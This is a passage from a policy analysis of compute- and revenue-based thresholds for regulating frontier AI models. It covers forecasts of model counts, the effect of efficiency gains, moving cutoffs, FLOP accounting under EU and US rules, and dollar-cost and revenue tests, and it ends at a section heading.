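Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how the counts will grow in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They start with the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following a pattern from 2017 to 2023 in which about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They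 ran this calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 per cent interval in brackets.

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
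| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The totals are cumulative, but the number of new models each year matters more for outside testers. The medians imply about 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026 and 34 in 2028. Above 10^25, the yearly number rises from about 32 to 48 over the same period.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar result by another method. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 forecast ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. This projection and Kumar and Manning's are not independent, since both extrapolate from Epoch's database of notable models. When Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, every count fell inside their intervals, but the method had used data from those years.

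The forecasts could be wrong in either direction. The database omits many smaller models. When Epoch made its forecast, it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. These omissions matter less near the frontier, where nearly every model attracts attention, but they will matter more for the 10^25 FLOP cutoff as the largest models exceed it by more.

On the other hand, developers may put less of their compute into very large training runs than the forecasts assume. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they spend a lot of it on experiments to find better training methods before a big run. Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending, according to the title of a March 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Computing capacity has also grown more slowly than 4.1-fold by at least one measure.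 Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, though chip sales differ from the compute that developers use for AI.

### Hooker's objections

Hooker doubts that compute tracks risk well enough to justify any fixed cutoff. Her first piece of evidence is the progress of small models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best average score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many. She attributes these gains to better data and training techniques, many of which add little or nothing to training compute.

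(Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models, and some of her examples of efficient small models are Cohere's own. The company published a shorter version of her argument for policymakers as *The Limits of Thresholds*.)

Her examples show that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, but they are weaker evidence that a model below the cutoff can match the best models of its time. Most of them compare a newer model with an older one, and none of the models she names in these comparisons is on Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. She also measures size in parameters, which overstates the difference in compute because a small model can train on far more data than a large one. Heim and Koessler claim only that cutting compute weakens a model built with the same methods, which is narrower than the claim she attacks.

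Hooker's second objection is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict only a model's loss. Performance on useful tasks improves much less regularly with scale, although code generation has been fairly predictable. In addition, researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires a training run. She concludes that there is little scientific support for using an exact amount of compute to sort models by risk.

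Heim and Koessler agree that the link is loose, but they argue that if nobody can tell what the next large model will be able to do, that is a reason to examine it. They say Hooker overlooks the difference between using compute to select a model for scrutiny and using it to decide what safeguards the model must have. This is a good defense of using compute to trigger a duty to evaluate, but it doesn't help a legislator choose between 10^25 and 10^26. Hooker's criticism still holds for that choice, because both are round numbers that policymakers set near the training compute of the largest models of the time.

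One of her complaints no longer applies. In 2024 she said the American threshold risked being "decorative" because no model in use met it, but a year later at least one did.

She also points out that different kinds of models need different amounts of compute to reach the same quality. A multilingual model needs more compute than an English-only model, so a single cutoff could burden developers who are trying to widen access to the technology. Separate cutoffs for each type would be fairer, but regulators would have to choose and maintain several numbers.

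### How fast a fixed cutoff loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, through better data, model designs and training methods. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, a level that takes C operations to reach now will take C / r^t operations after t years. The compute required falls tenfold in log 10 / log r years, which is about 2.1 years if r is 3 and about 1.3 years if r is 6.

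Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how much compute a later developer would need to reproduce it.

| Years later | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A cutoff at 10^26 would cover the first such model but miss its successors almost immediately. Setting it at 10^25 would give lawmakers a margin of 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one. Legal requirements can easily take that long to start, since Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028.

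Researchers still dispute the actual rate, despite estimates published in December 2025 by Ho and colleagues and by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. Heim and Koessler give two reasons such estimates are hard to compare. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to hold constant, and benchmark scores can jump where loss changes smoothly. They also haven't agreed on when to measure. Fine-tuning or clever prompting after the main training run can greatly improve a model with little extra compute, so a researcher who counts those gains will find faster progress than one who doesn't. A tenfold annual rate would use up the whole margin between 10^26 and 10^25 in one year.

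The money needed to train a model to a given ability falls faster than the compute needed. With efficiency tripling each year and chips giving twice as much computation per dollar every 2.1 years, the cost falls about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that costs $70 million to train today would cost $7 million in about 19 months.

Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency improvement as an upper limit on how fast the cutoff may need to fall, because a given ability can become less dangerous as society prepares for it. For example, software companies might use the same models to find and repair security flaws. Lowering the cutoff would also bring in more small developers each year, as the technology comes within their reach. Rising efficiency is therefore a reason to lower the cutoff to keep covering equally dangerous models, but also a reason to raise it so that the burden stays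 on companies that can bear it.

### What a cutoff misses

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because of the danger from smaller, specialised models. He warned that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. His argument applies both to general-purpose models that perform well with little training compute and to narrow models built for a field such as biology, but the evidence differs between the two.

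Distillation can reduce the compute needed for a general-purpose model by training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, describes a student that stays under 10^25 FLOP and is nearly as capable as its teacher. The student might still fall under the EU's rules, because regulators there can also use benchmarks and other indicators to classify a model. A rule based only on compute has no other way to cover a model below its cutoff. This gap matters most when a different company trains the student. A developer that trained both models would already be covered because of the teacher, even if the rule required no separate test of the student.

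A model can also improve by using more computation when it answers, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning first or by producing many answers and picking the best. It can also search outside documents for information it never learned in training. None of this changes its training compute. Hooker cites research which found that such improvements, made after the main training run, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

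Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators set the cutoff with the improved system in mind, and perhaps lower it about tenfold to allow for techniques not yet invented. That would cover much of the 5- to 20-fold range but not its upper end. In 2024, they expected that such techniques wouldn't give a model the equivalent of several generations of growth in compute.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It was more capable than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year, but probably used less training compute. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is about right, GPT-5 was below the American cutoff of 10^26, and a strict reading of that cutoff would have left out one of the most capable models in the world. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's training compute, and whether the model falls below the cutoff depends on how a rule counts the later stages of training. Conversely, xAI trained Grok 4 on more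 data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

These cases weaken the claim that the most capable model always has the most training compute. They are weaker evidence against using 10^25 FLOP as a filter, since GPT-5 very probably exceeded that threshold.

Newsom's point about specialised models is harder to answer. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. Biological tools, such as programs that predict the shape of proteins, generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models need, according to Heim and Koessler, so no cutoff meant for large language models will cover them.

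The 2023 executive order tried to address this with a separate cutoff of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the letters of DNA. Hooker lists several problems with it. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the cutoff about sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than its predecessors, which suggests that the cutoff was too low. A developer could also avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set. At least two models with biological abilities, Galactica-120B and a version of Llama adapted for proteins, probably fell outside the definition for this reason.

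Heim and Koessler are unsure that a compute cutoff makes sense in biology. Researchers have little evidence of scaling laws for biological models, and data quality seems to matter more than the amount of compute. Many laboratories can also afford a training run of 10^23 FLOP, so a cutoff at that level might overwhelm a regulator. Newsom was therefore right that a compute cutoff leaves out specialised models, but this is a better argument for adding separate rules on biological models than for dropping the cutoff on general ones.

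### How soon open-weight models catch up

Missing a model matters more if it is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can download the model and run or modify it on their own computer. The developer can't recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest among the open-weight models. The lag may differ in biology or other fields.

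Over this lag of six and a half months, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 1.8 at the slower efficiency rate above and 2.6 at the faster one. A follower could then match a closed model trained with 10^26 FLOP using roughly 4 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American cutoff but well above the European one. It might need even less if it also used distillation.

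Supporters of a high cutoff can reply that testing the first model provides a warning. If outside testers find that a closed model can break into computer networks, the government and software companies have about half a year to prepare before people can download something similar. The warning helps only if testing happens before or soon after release and somebody acts on the result. An annual audit could reveal the danger after the open-weight version is available.

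### A fixed or a moving cutoff

Lawmakers could set the cutoff relative to the largest model of the day instead of choosing a permanent number. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses both approaches. It calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than a fixed 10^23 FLOP, and "frontier" if it ranked among the top ten by training compute when it came out.

Kumar and Manning describe a possible moving cutoff. At the start of each quarter, a regulator would identify the existing model trained with the most compute. Any model trained that quarter with at least a tenth as much compute would be covered. The number of newly covered models would then stay roughly level, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The intervals are wide, from 6 to 35 models, but they don't show the steady growth that a fixed cutoff produces. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest model's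 compute would reduce the median to between 6 and 8 a year.

A steady number suits a field with only a few hundred specialised evaluators, and it saves the legislature from amending the law whenever training runs grow. Hooker favours a moving threshold for similar reasons and compares it with the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income and so rises with wages. She would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures of risk and not on compute alone. However, the number of models selected would depend on which models the regulator counts. If 160 notable models appeared in a year, her rule would select 8 to 16 of them, but it would select far more if the regulator counted every model uploaded to the internet.

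With a moving cutoff, one company's spending could exempt its competitors' new models from testing, even though those models would be no safer. Grok 4 is the largest known model, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cutoff would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. About half a dozen models on Epoch's list reach it. If a company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the cutoff would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a new model trained with as much compute as Grok-3 would no longer be covered.

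Efficiency gains make this worse. Kumar and Manning cite research showing that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If the cutoff rises at that pace while the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold, an ability that requires exactly the cutoff today will require only a twelfth to a fifteenth of it a year later. With a fixed cutoff, it would require a third. Kumar and Manning point out that whether this drop matters depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute ability or from its position relative to the frontier. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous however many better models exist, but unknown abilities are most likely to appear in the largest models of the time.

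A moving cutoff also requires the regulator to know how much compute the largest model used. The lack of public figures for 2026 shows how difficult that would be without mandatory reporting. Developers need to know the cutoff in advance, since a training run can last for months and the cutoff might move before the run ends. Kumar and Manning's rule partly addresses this by fixing the cutoff for three months at a time.

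The EU's law sets a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it defines the models of concern as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Heim and Koessler read this definition as covering a group that changes as the frontier advances. On their reading, the European Commission should have raised the threshold as models grew, but it had not done so by early December 2026.

A legislature could also use a fixed cutoff for cheap duties and a moving one for expensive duties. For example, the law could require every developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP to notify the government and publish its own test results, but require outside evaluation only for models within a factor of ten of the largest. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, evaluators would then examine about 15 new models a year, and the government would still know about the 40 or so above 10^25 FLOP that appear in 2027. A dangerous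 model well below the frontier could still escape outside testing, but the regulator would know it existed and could order a closer look if the law allowed it.

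## Counting a model's training compute

To find out whether its model exceeds 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, a developer can calculate the training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods and give detailed instructions on what to count. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority.

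### Counting from the model or from the chips

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each training token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into the model's prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. With P parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is roughly:

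C ≈ 6 × P × D

Austria's regulator RTR puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article on the German site digital-magazin.de. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

Many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. For these models, P should be the number of parameters used for each token, known as active parameters. A developer that entered all 500 billion parameters of a model with 50 billion active ones would overstate its compute tenfold.

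Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 2.9 × 10^11 FLOP. The model would cross 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 340 trillion. This calculation doesn't show whether the model crossed either threshold, because that depends on how much data Mistral used. But 34 trillion tokens is a realistic amount. Some of the small models in the Commission's worked examples had 36 trillion, and none had close to 340 trillion.

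The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design. It multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed (H) and their utilisation (U), the share of that peak they achieved on average:

C = N × L × H × U

Utilisation is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an NVIDIA H100, and achieves 40 per cent utilisation. The chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so they pass 10^25 operations in less than three days and reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

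The chip method can distort the total in two ways. First, chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally at any precision, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit speed could report about half the true total. Second, developers often repeat some calculations during training to save memory. The Commission lets them leave these repeats out, and the formula based on parameters and tokens doesn't include them, but a count based on chip activity may include them.

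### What goes into the total

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from massive amounts of varied data. Post-training refines it through fine-tuning on narrower datasets and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. California's SB 53 counts compute from both stages. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, also counts compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification".

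(The July text needs some repair here. It gives the cutoff as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. It also defines a substantial modification as a change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its parameters, which may take no training compute at all.)

In 2024, Heim and Koessler gave reasons to count only pre-training compute. Researchers had derived the scaling laws from it, fine-tuning usually took too little compute to matter, and tracking fine-tuning was impractical because many companies fine-tune the same model many times. The one exception they mentioned on size was Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. The argument about size no longer holds if a developer makes reinforcement learning a large part of training. Whether to count compute used after pre-training can then decide whether a law applies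 to a model, as it may for GPT-5.

The rules differ considerably beyond these two stages. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends a broader count than the Commission's. The table compares both with the July FRONTIER Act.

| Use of compute | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
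| Fine-tuning done only for safety | Count | Leave out | Count |
| Writing private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Count | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Count, unless it is an existing open model | Not mentioned |
| Training the models that go into a merged model | Count | Count, unless they are existing open models | Not mentioned |
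| Abandoned runs and experiments | Leave out if they only taught the staff something | Count discarded branches of training; basic research is a grey area | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | Leave out | Leave out | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is computer-generated training material. If a developer's model writes 100 examples and the developer trains on the best ten, the Commission wants the developer to count the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed the full set to find those ten. The exception is synthetic data that anyone can download, which a developer may be unable to tell apart from other public text.

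The biggest disagreement is over how much of the teacher model's compute to count in distillation. Suppose a developer trains a student with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters generated two trillion of those tokens. Generating a token takes only the two operations per active parameter needed for a prediction, so this adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. By the Commission's method, the student's total is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's cutoff. If the developer also had to count the teacher's training compute, say 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the total would be far above the American cutoff.

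The Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train teacher models, according to Casper and colleagues, but the final guidelines do not. Casper and colleagues think this leaves out much of what goes into developing a model. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the training of a stronger DeepSeek model from which it partly learned. On the other hand, counting the teacher in full would put a tiny autocomplete program for phones above 10^26 if it had learned from a large enough model. Many such students would be harmless, and the same teacher's full training compute would count toward each of them.

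A law can also cover distilled models explicitly, with no need to add up their compute. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a version of New York's RAISE Act that covered models above both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute cost, along with any model distilled from one of these. An Arizona bill used the same criteria.

A developer can merge two models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. The Commission adds up the compute used to train each model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two fine-tuned versions using 5 × 10^23 FLOP each, and then merges them. The total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP if the shared pre-training is counted once, but 1.3 × 10^25 if it is counted twice. Counting it once seems more sensible because the developer ran it only once, but the guidelines don't specify which method to use.

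Casper and colleagues leave out work done purely for safety, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. The Commission's rule is easier to check because it counts any training that changes the model's parameters, so nobody has to decide whether the training made the model safer, more capable or both.

### Crossing the line after pre-training

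A model that starts below a cutoff can cross it later. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It then runs reinforcement learning in which the model generates 3 trillion tokens of attempted answers and trains on all of them. Generating the answers takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and training on them takes 1.8 × 10^24, so the total rises to 1.08 × 10^25 and the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

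The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's life, even after release. It therefore expects the developer to estimate the model's total compute before that run begins and to keep tracking it afterwards. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross 10^25. In the example, a developer that planned the reinforcement learning from the beginning would have to notify the Commission before or soon after pre-training started, while one that decided on it a year later would have two weeks from that decision.

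Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer could likewise become covered through later training that took its model past 10^26 operations. If it also met the company-size tests for a large developer, it would have to hire a compliance auditor within 90 days or within a year of the law's enactment, whichever was later.

Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will exceed the one-third threshold only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission chose a fraction because each token of further training takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed FLOP threshold would treat the same modification differently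 depending on the model's size.

A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must use a fixed limit instead. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For all other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, because the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23. A company modifying a model whose developer doesn't disclose its training compute may therefore face a stricter limit than one modifying Llama, even if both originals took the same compute to train.

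If the Commission raised the EU's main cutoff, the substitute would rise with it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

The one-third rule seems to leave a small gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the cutoff. But the second company doesn't become a provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first company's model is still below the cutoff. The same can happen with any original above 7.5 × 10^24. The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third figure is only an indication of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the actual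 test.

The July FRONTIER Act has no such fraction. Because its compute total includes the original training run, a hospital that lightly fine-tunes a downloaded model might count as having "trained" a frontier model. The definition could also be read more narrowly, as covering only developers that modify their own models. The hospital probably wouldn't need an outside audit either way, because it wouldn't meet the spending test, but under the broader reading it would have to publish reports as a frontier developer. California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed this with a second threshold for further work on an already covered model.

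### Tests based on the cost of compute

Some bills express the cutoff in dollars. The run of 10^26 FLOP described above uses 100,000 chips for about 694 hours, or 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $139 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million.

Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate for 10^26 operations was about $70 million, although their price of $1.80 per chip-hour was nearly the same as the one used here. Their figures imply that each chip performs about 7 × 10^14 useful operations per second, compared with 4 × 10^14 here. Reasonable estimates of the same run's cost can therefore differ by a factor of two, and a $100 million threshold falls between these two estimates.

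SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that compute cost more than $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the dollar test makes no difference, because any run above 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million. Once the price falls below $1.44, the test starts to exempt some models above 10^26 FLOP. If computation per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, that price drop would take about a year.

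| Years from now | Cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP | Compute that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | $72 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 4 | $37 million | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

A cost test therefore works like a compute cutoff that rises as chips improve. It continues to exempt developers with small budgets, but it also exempts larger and larger models. After four years, a developer could train a model with 2.5 times the compute of the American cutoff and still spend less than $100 million. Rental prices also depend on supply and demand, so a chip shortage could temporarily raise them and make the test cover models that would have been exempt a year earlier.

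The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, relies on cost and gives no FLOP figure. Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) introduced it on 23 July. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. The bill doesn't require outside testing, but a testing law could use the same trigger. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

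The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US cloud price, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine the price, whereas SB 1047 left that to the developer's reasonable judgement. An official price prevents a company from avoiding coverage through a cheap long-term contract or by owning its chips. It also gives every company the same conversion from chip-hours to dollars.

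The bill's $100 million trigger uses the word "developed", which could include experiments and failed runs, although Broadband Breakfast describes the amount as the cost of training. A company that spent $40 million on compute for the final run and $70 million on compute for earlier experiments would be covered only if the experiments count. The bill also doesn't specify which date's prices apply. Compute that would have cost $120 million when the developer trained a system might cost $80 million two years later, and the system could then drop out of the law without becoming any less powerful. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could settle both questions then.

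Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would be enough to trigger a rule. Machine-generated text takes a lot of compute to produce, whereas human-written text takes none but costs much more, so a developer could stay below one threshold by switching from one kind to the other. The $100 million tests in SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't catch a developer that relied on expensive human data, because they count only the cost of computing. A cost figure helps when a developer pays to use another company's closed model, because the developer has the invoices but can't see how much compute its queries took.

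### Errors in the figure and who can check it

For pre-training, a developer knows the number of parameters and tokens almost exactly. Most of its uncertainty comes from synthetic data, reinforcement learning and the use of other companies' models. Before a run, it also has to guess what utilisation the chips will reach. In the example with 100,000 chips, utilisation of 35 per cent instead of 40 would give about 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP after 29 days, while 50 per cent would give 1.25 × 10^26, so the same plan could end up on either side of the American cutoff.

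The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent in either direction if the estimate reflects the developer's best judgement and the developer documents its assumptions. The true value for a model reported at 8 × 10^24 could therefore be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. If the developer has stayed within the margin, only a reported figure below about 7.7 × 10^24 rules out a true value above the cutoff. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer arrived at it.

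Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores can easily be off by a factor of two, so they can't show whether a model near a threshold is above or below it. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether they exceed the lower 10^23 threshold. That is plausible because companies have their own records, but it is little help to a regulator who has to take their word.

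A regulator with access to those records can compare the two counting methods. If a developer reports 100 billion active parameters and 14 trillion tokens, its chip logs should show about 8.4 × 10^24 operations for pre-training. If the logged figure is much larger, the regulator would need an explanation, which could be an unreported training stage or unusually heavy recomputation, for example. In the EU, the AI Office can request technical documentation on a model's design, training process, computing resources and energy use, which covers most of the information required for this comparison.

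The EU also gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

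Cloud companies could provide an independent check on developers that rent their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which the cloud company estimates a customer's total compute from the chips' utilisation, running time and peak speed. Cloud companies already collect much of this data for billing. The total alone wouldn't show whether the customer used the chips for one large training run, several small ones or a chatbot answering the public. Developers that own their data centres have no such outside record.

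Casper and colleagues propose that each developer write an itemised report that an auditor can check. For every activity, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation and justify any estimate or exemption. But the July FRONTIER Act would require a compliance auditor only for companies that already count as large frontier developers. A company that estimated its largest model's training compute at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would not have to hire one, so someone else would have to check whether the true figure was above 10^26. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least let the Secretary of Homeland Security subpoena the documents.

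## Defining the revenue and R&D spending tests

Company-size tests need definitions as much as compute cutoffs do. A $500 million revenue threshold can apply to one company or its whole corporate group, and to AI sales or all sales. Spending on "AI research and development" is even harder to define because companies have no common way of recording it.

### What revenue measures

California uses revenue to decide which frontier developers can bear its heavier duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, explains that stricter disclosure duties are reserved for better-resourced developers. Revenue also partly reflects how widely people use a company's products. At $20 a month, a company needs about 2.1 million subscribers to bring in $500 million a year.

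Revenue is a loose guide to whether a laboratory can pay for an audit and to how many people use its models. A laboratory with $600 million in sales may be losing billions, while one with no sales could easily pay for an audit if it has raised billions from investors. A single large contract can bring in as much revenue as two million subscribers, and users of a free chatbot bring in none.

Companies already calculate revenue for investors and tax authorities under long-established rules, which is its advantage as a test. But people can still disagree about how those rules apply, and neither California's law nor the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act defines "gross revenues". Suppose customers pay $600 million for a laboratory's models through a cloud company that keeps 20 per cent. Under US accounting rules, the laboratory records the full $600 million if it controls the service before the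 customer receives it, but only its $480 million share if the cloud company does. Only the first figure exceeds California's $500 million threshold.

Interest matters even more for the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold of $50 million in 36 months. Accountants usually list interest separately from sales, but federal tax rules include it in a company's gross receipts. A laboratory that keeps $1 billion in the bank at 4 per cent earns $120 million in interest over three years. If interest counts as revenue, that laboratory meets the threshold without selling anything, and the revenue test would exempt few well-funded laboratories. A one-line definition could settle whether interest counts.

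### Whole-company and AI-derived revenue

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act count all of a company's revenue. Anthropic's June 2026 framework counts only "AI-derived revenue", a term it doesn't define. The two figures are almost the same for a company that sells only AI, but a conglomerate's total revenue can be far larger than its revenue from AI.

Suppose a software company has 40 million subscribers who each now pay $360 a year for an office package. The company raised the price by $12 when it added an AI assistant, which it also sells separately for $60 a year. There are at least three ways to calculate how much of the package's revenue comes from AI.

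| Method | AI-derived revenue |
|---|---|
| Count only the price increase | $480 million |
| Divide the price in proportion to what each part costs alone | $2.1 billion |
| Count the whole subscription | $14.4 billion |

The first method puts the company below Anthropic's $500 million threshold, so a company that wanted to avoid coverage would choose it. The second is the most defensible, because US accounting rules already use it for many bundles. But it needs a separate price for each part, and a company can stop selling the assistant separately.

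Advertising revenue is harder to divide. A social network may use machine learning to choose every post and advertisement its users see. Nearly all of the network's revenue is AI-derived if those systems count as AI, but hardly any of it is if the term covers only chatbots and similar products.

Counting the whole company's revenue avoids these problems, but it can make a company "large" because of a business that has nothing to do with AI. Saudi Aramco, which is on Epoch AI's list of developers with models above 10^25 FLOP, would meet any revenue threshold on its oil sales. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned about this problem and about small developers with influential models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted that warning in opposing SB 53, arguing that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size".

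The working group's caution was narrower than the associations' argument. It advised against "customary" company measures that ignore how the AI industry works, which does not rule out measures designed for AI. Counting only AI-derived revenue would exclude income from unrelated businesses, but it would not address the problem of small developers.

Unrelated businesses are also less of a problem when a compute cutoff applies first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A supermarket chain that adapts a downloaded model doesn't appear to meet that condition, however large its sales. A chain that pays for a training run of that size is doing more than exploring AI, and it can afford the paperwork. Whole-company revenue is therefore the better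 measure for sparing companies that can't afford to comply, while AI-derived revenue is better for finding widely used AI products, provided the law says how to divide the revenue from a bundle.

### Models that earn nothing

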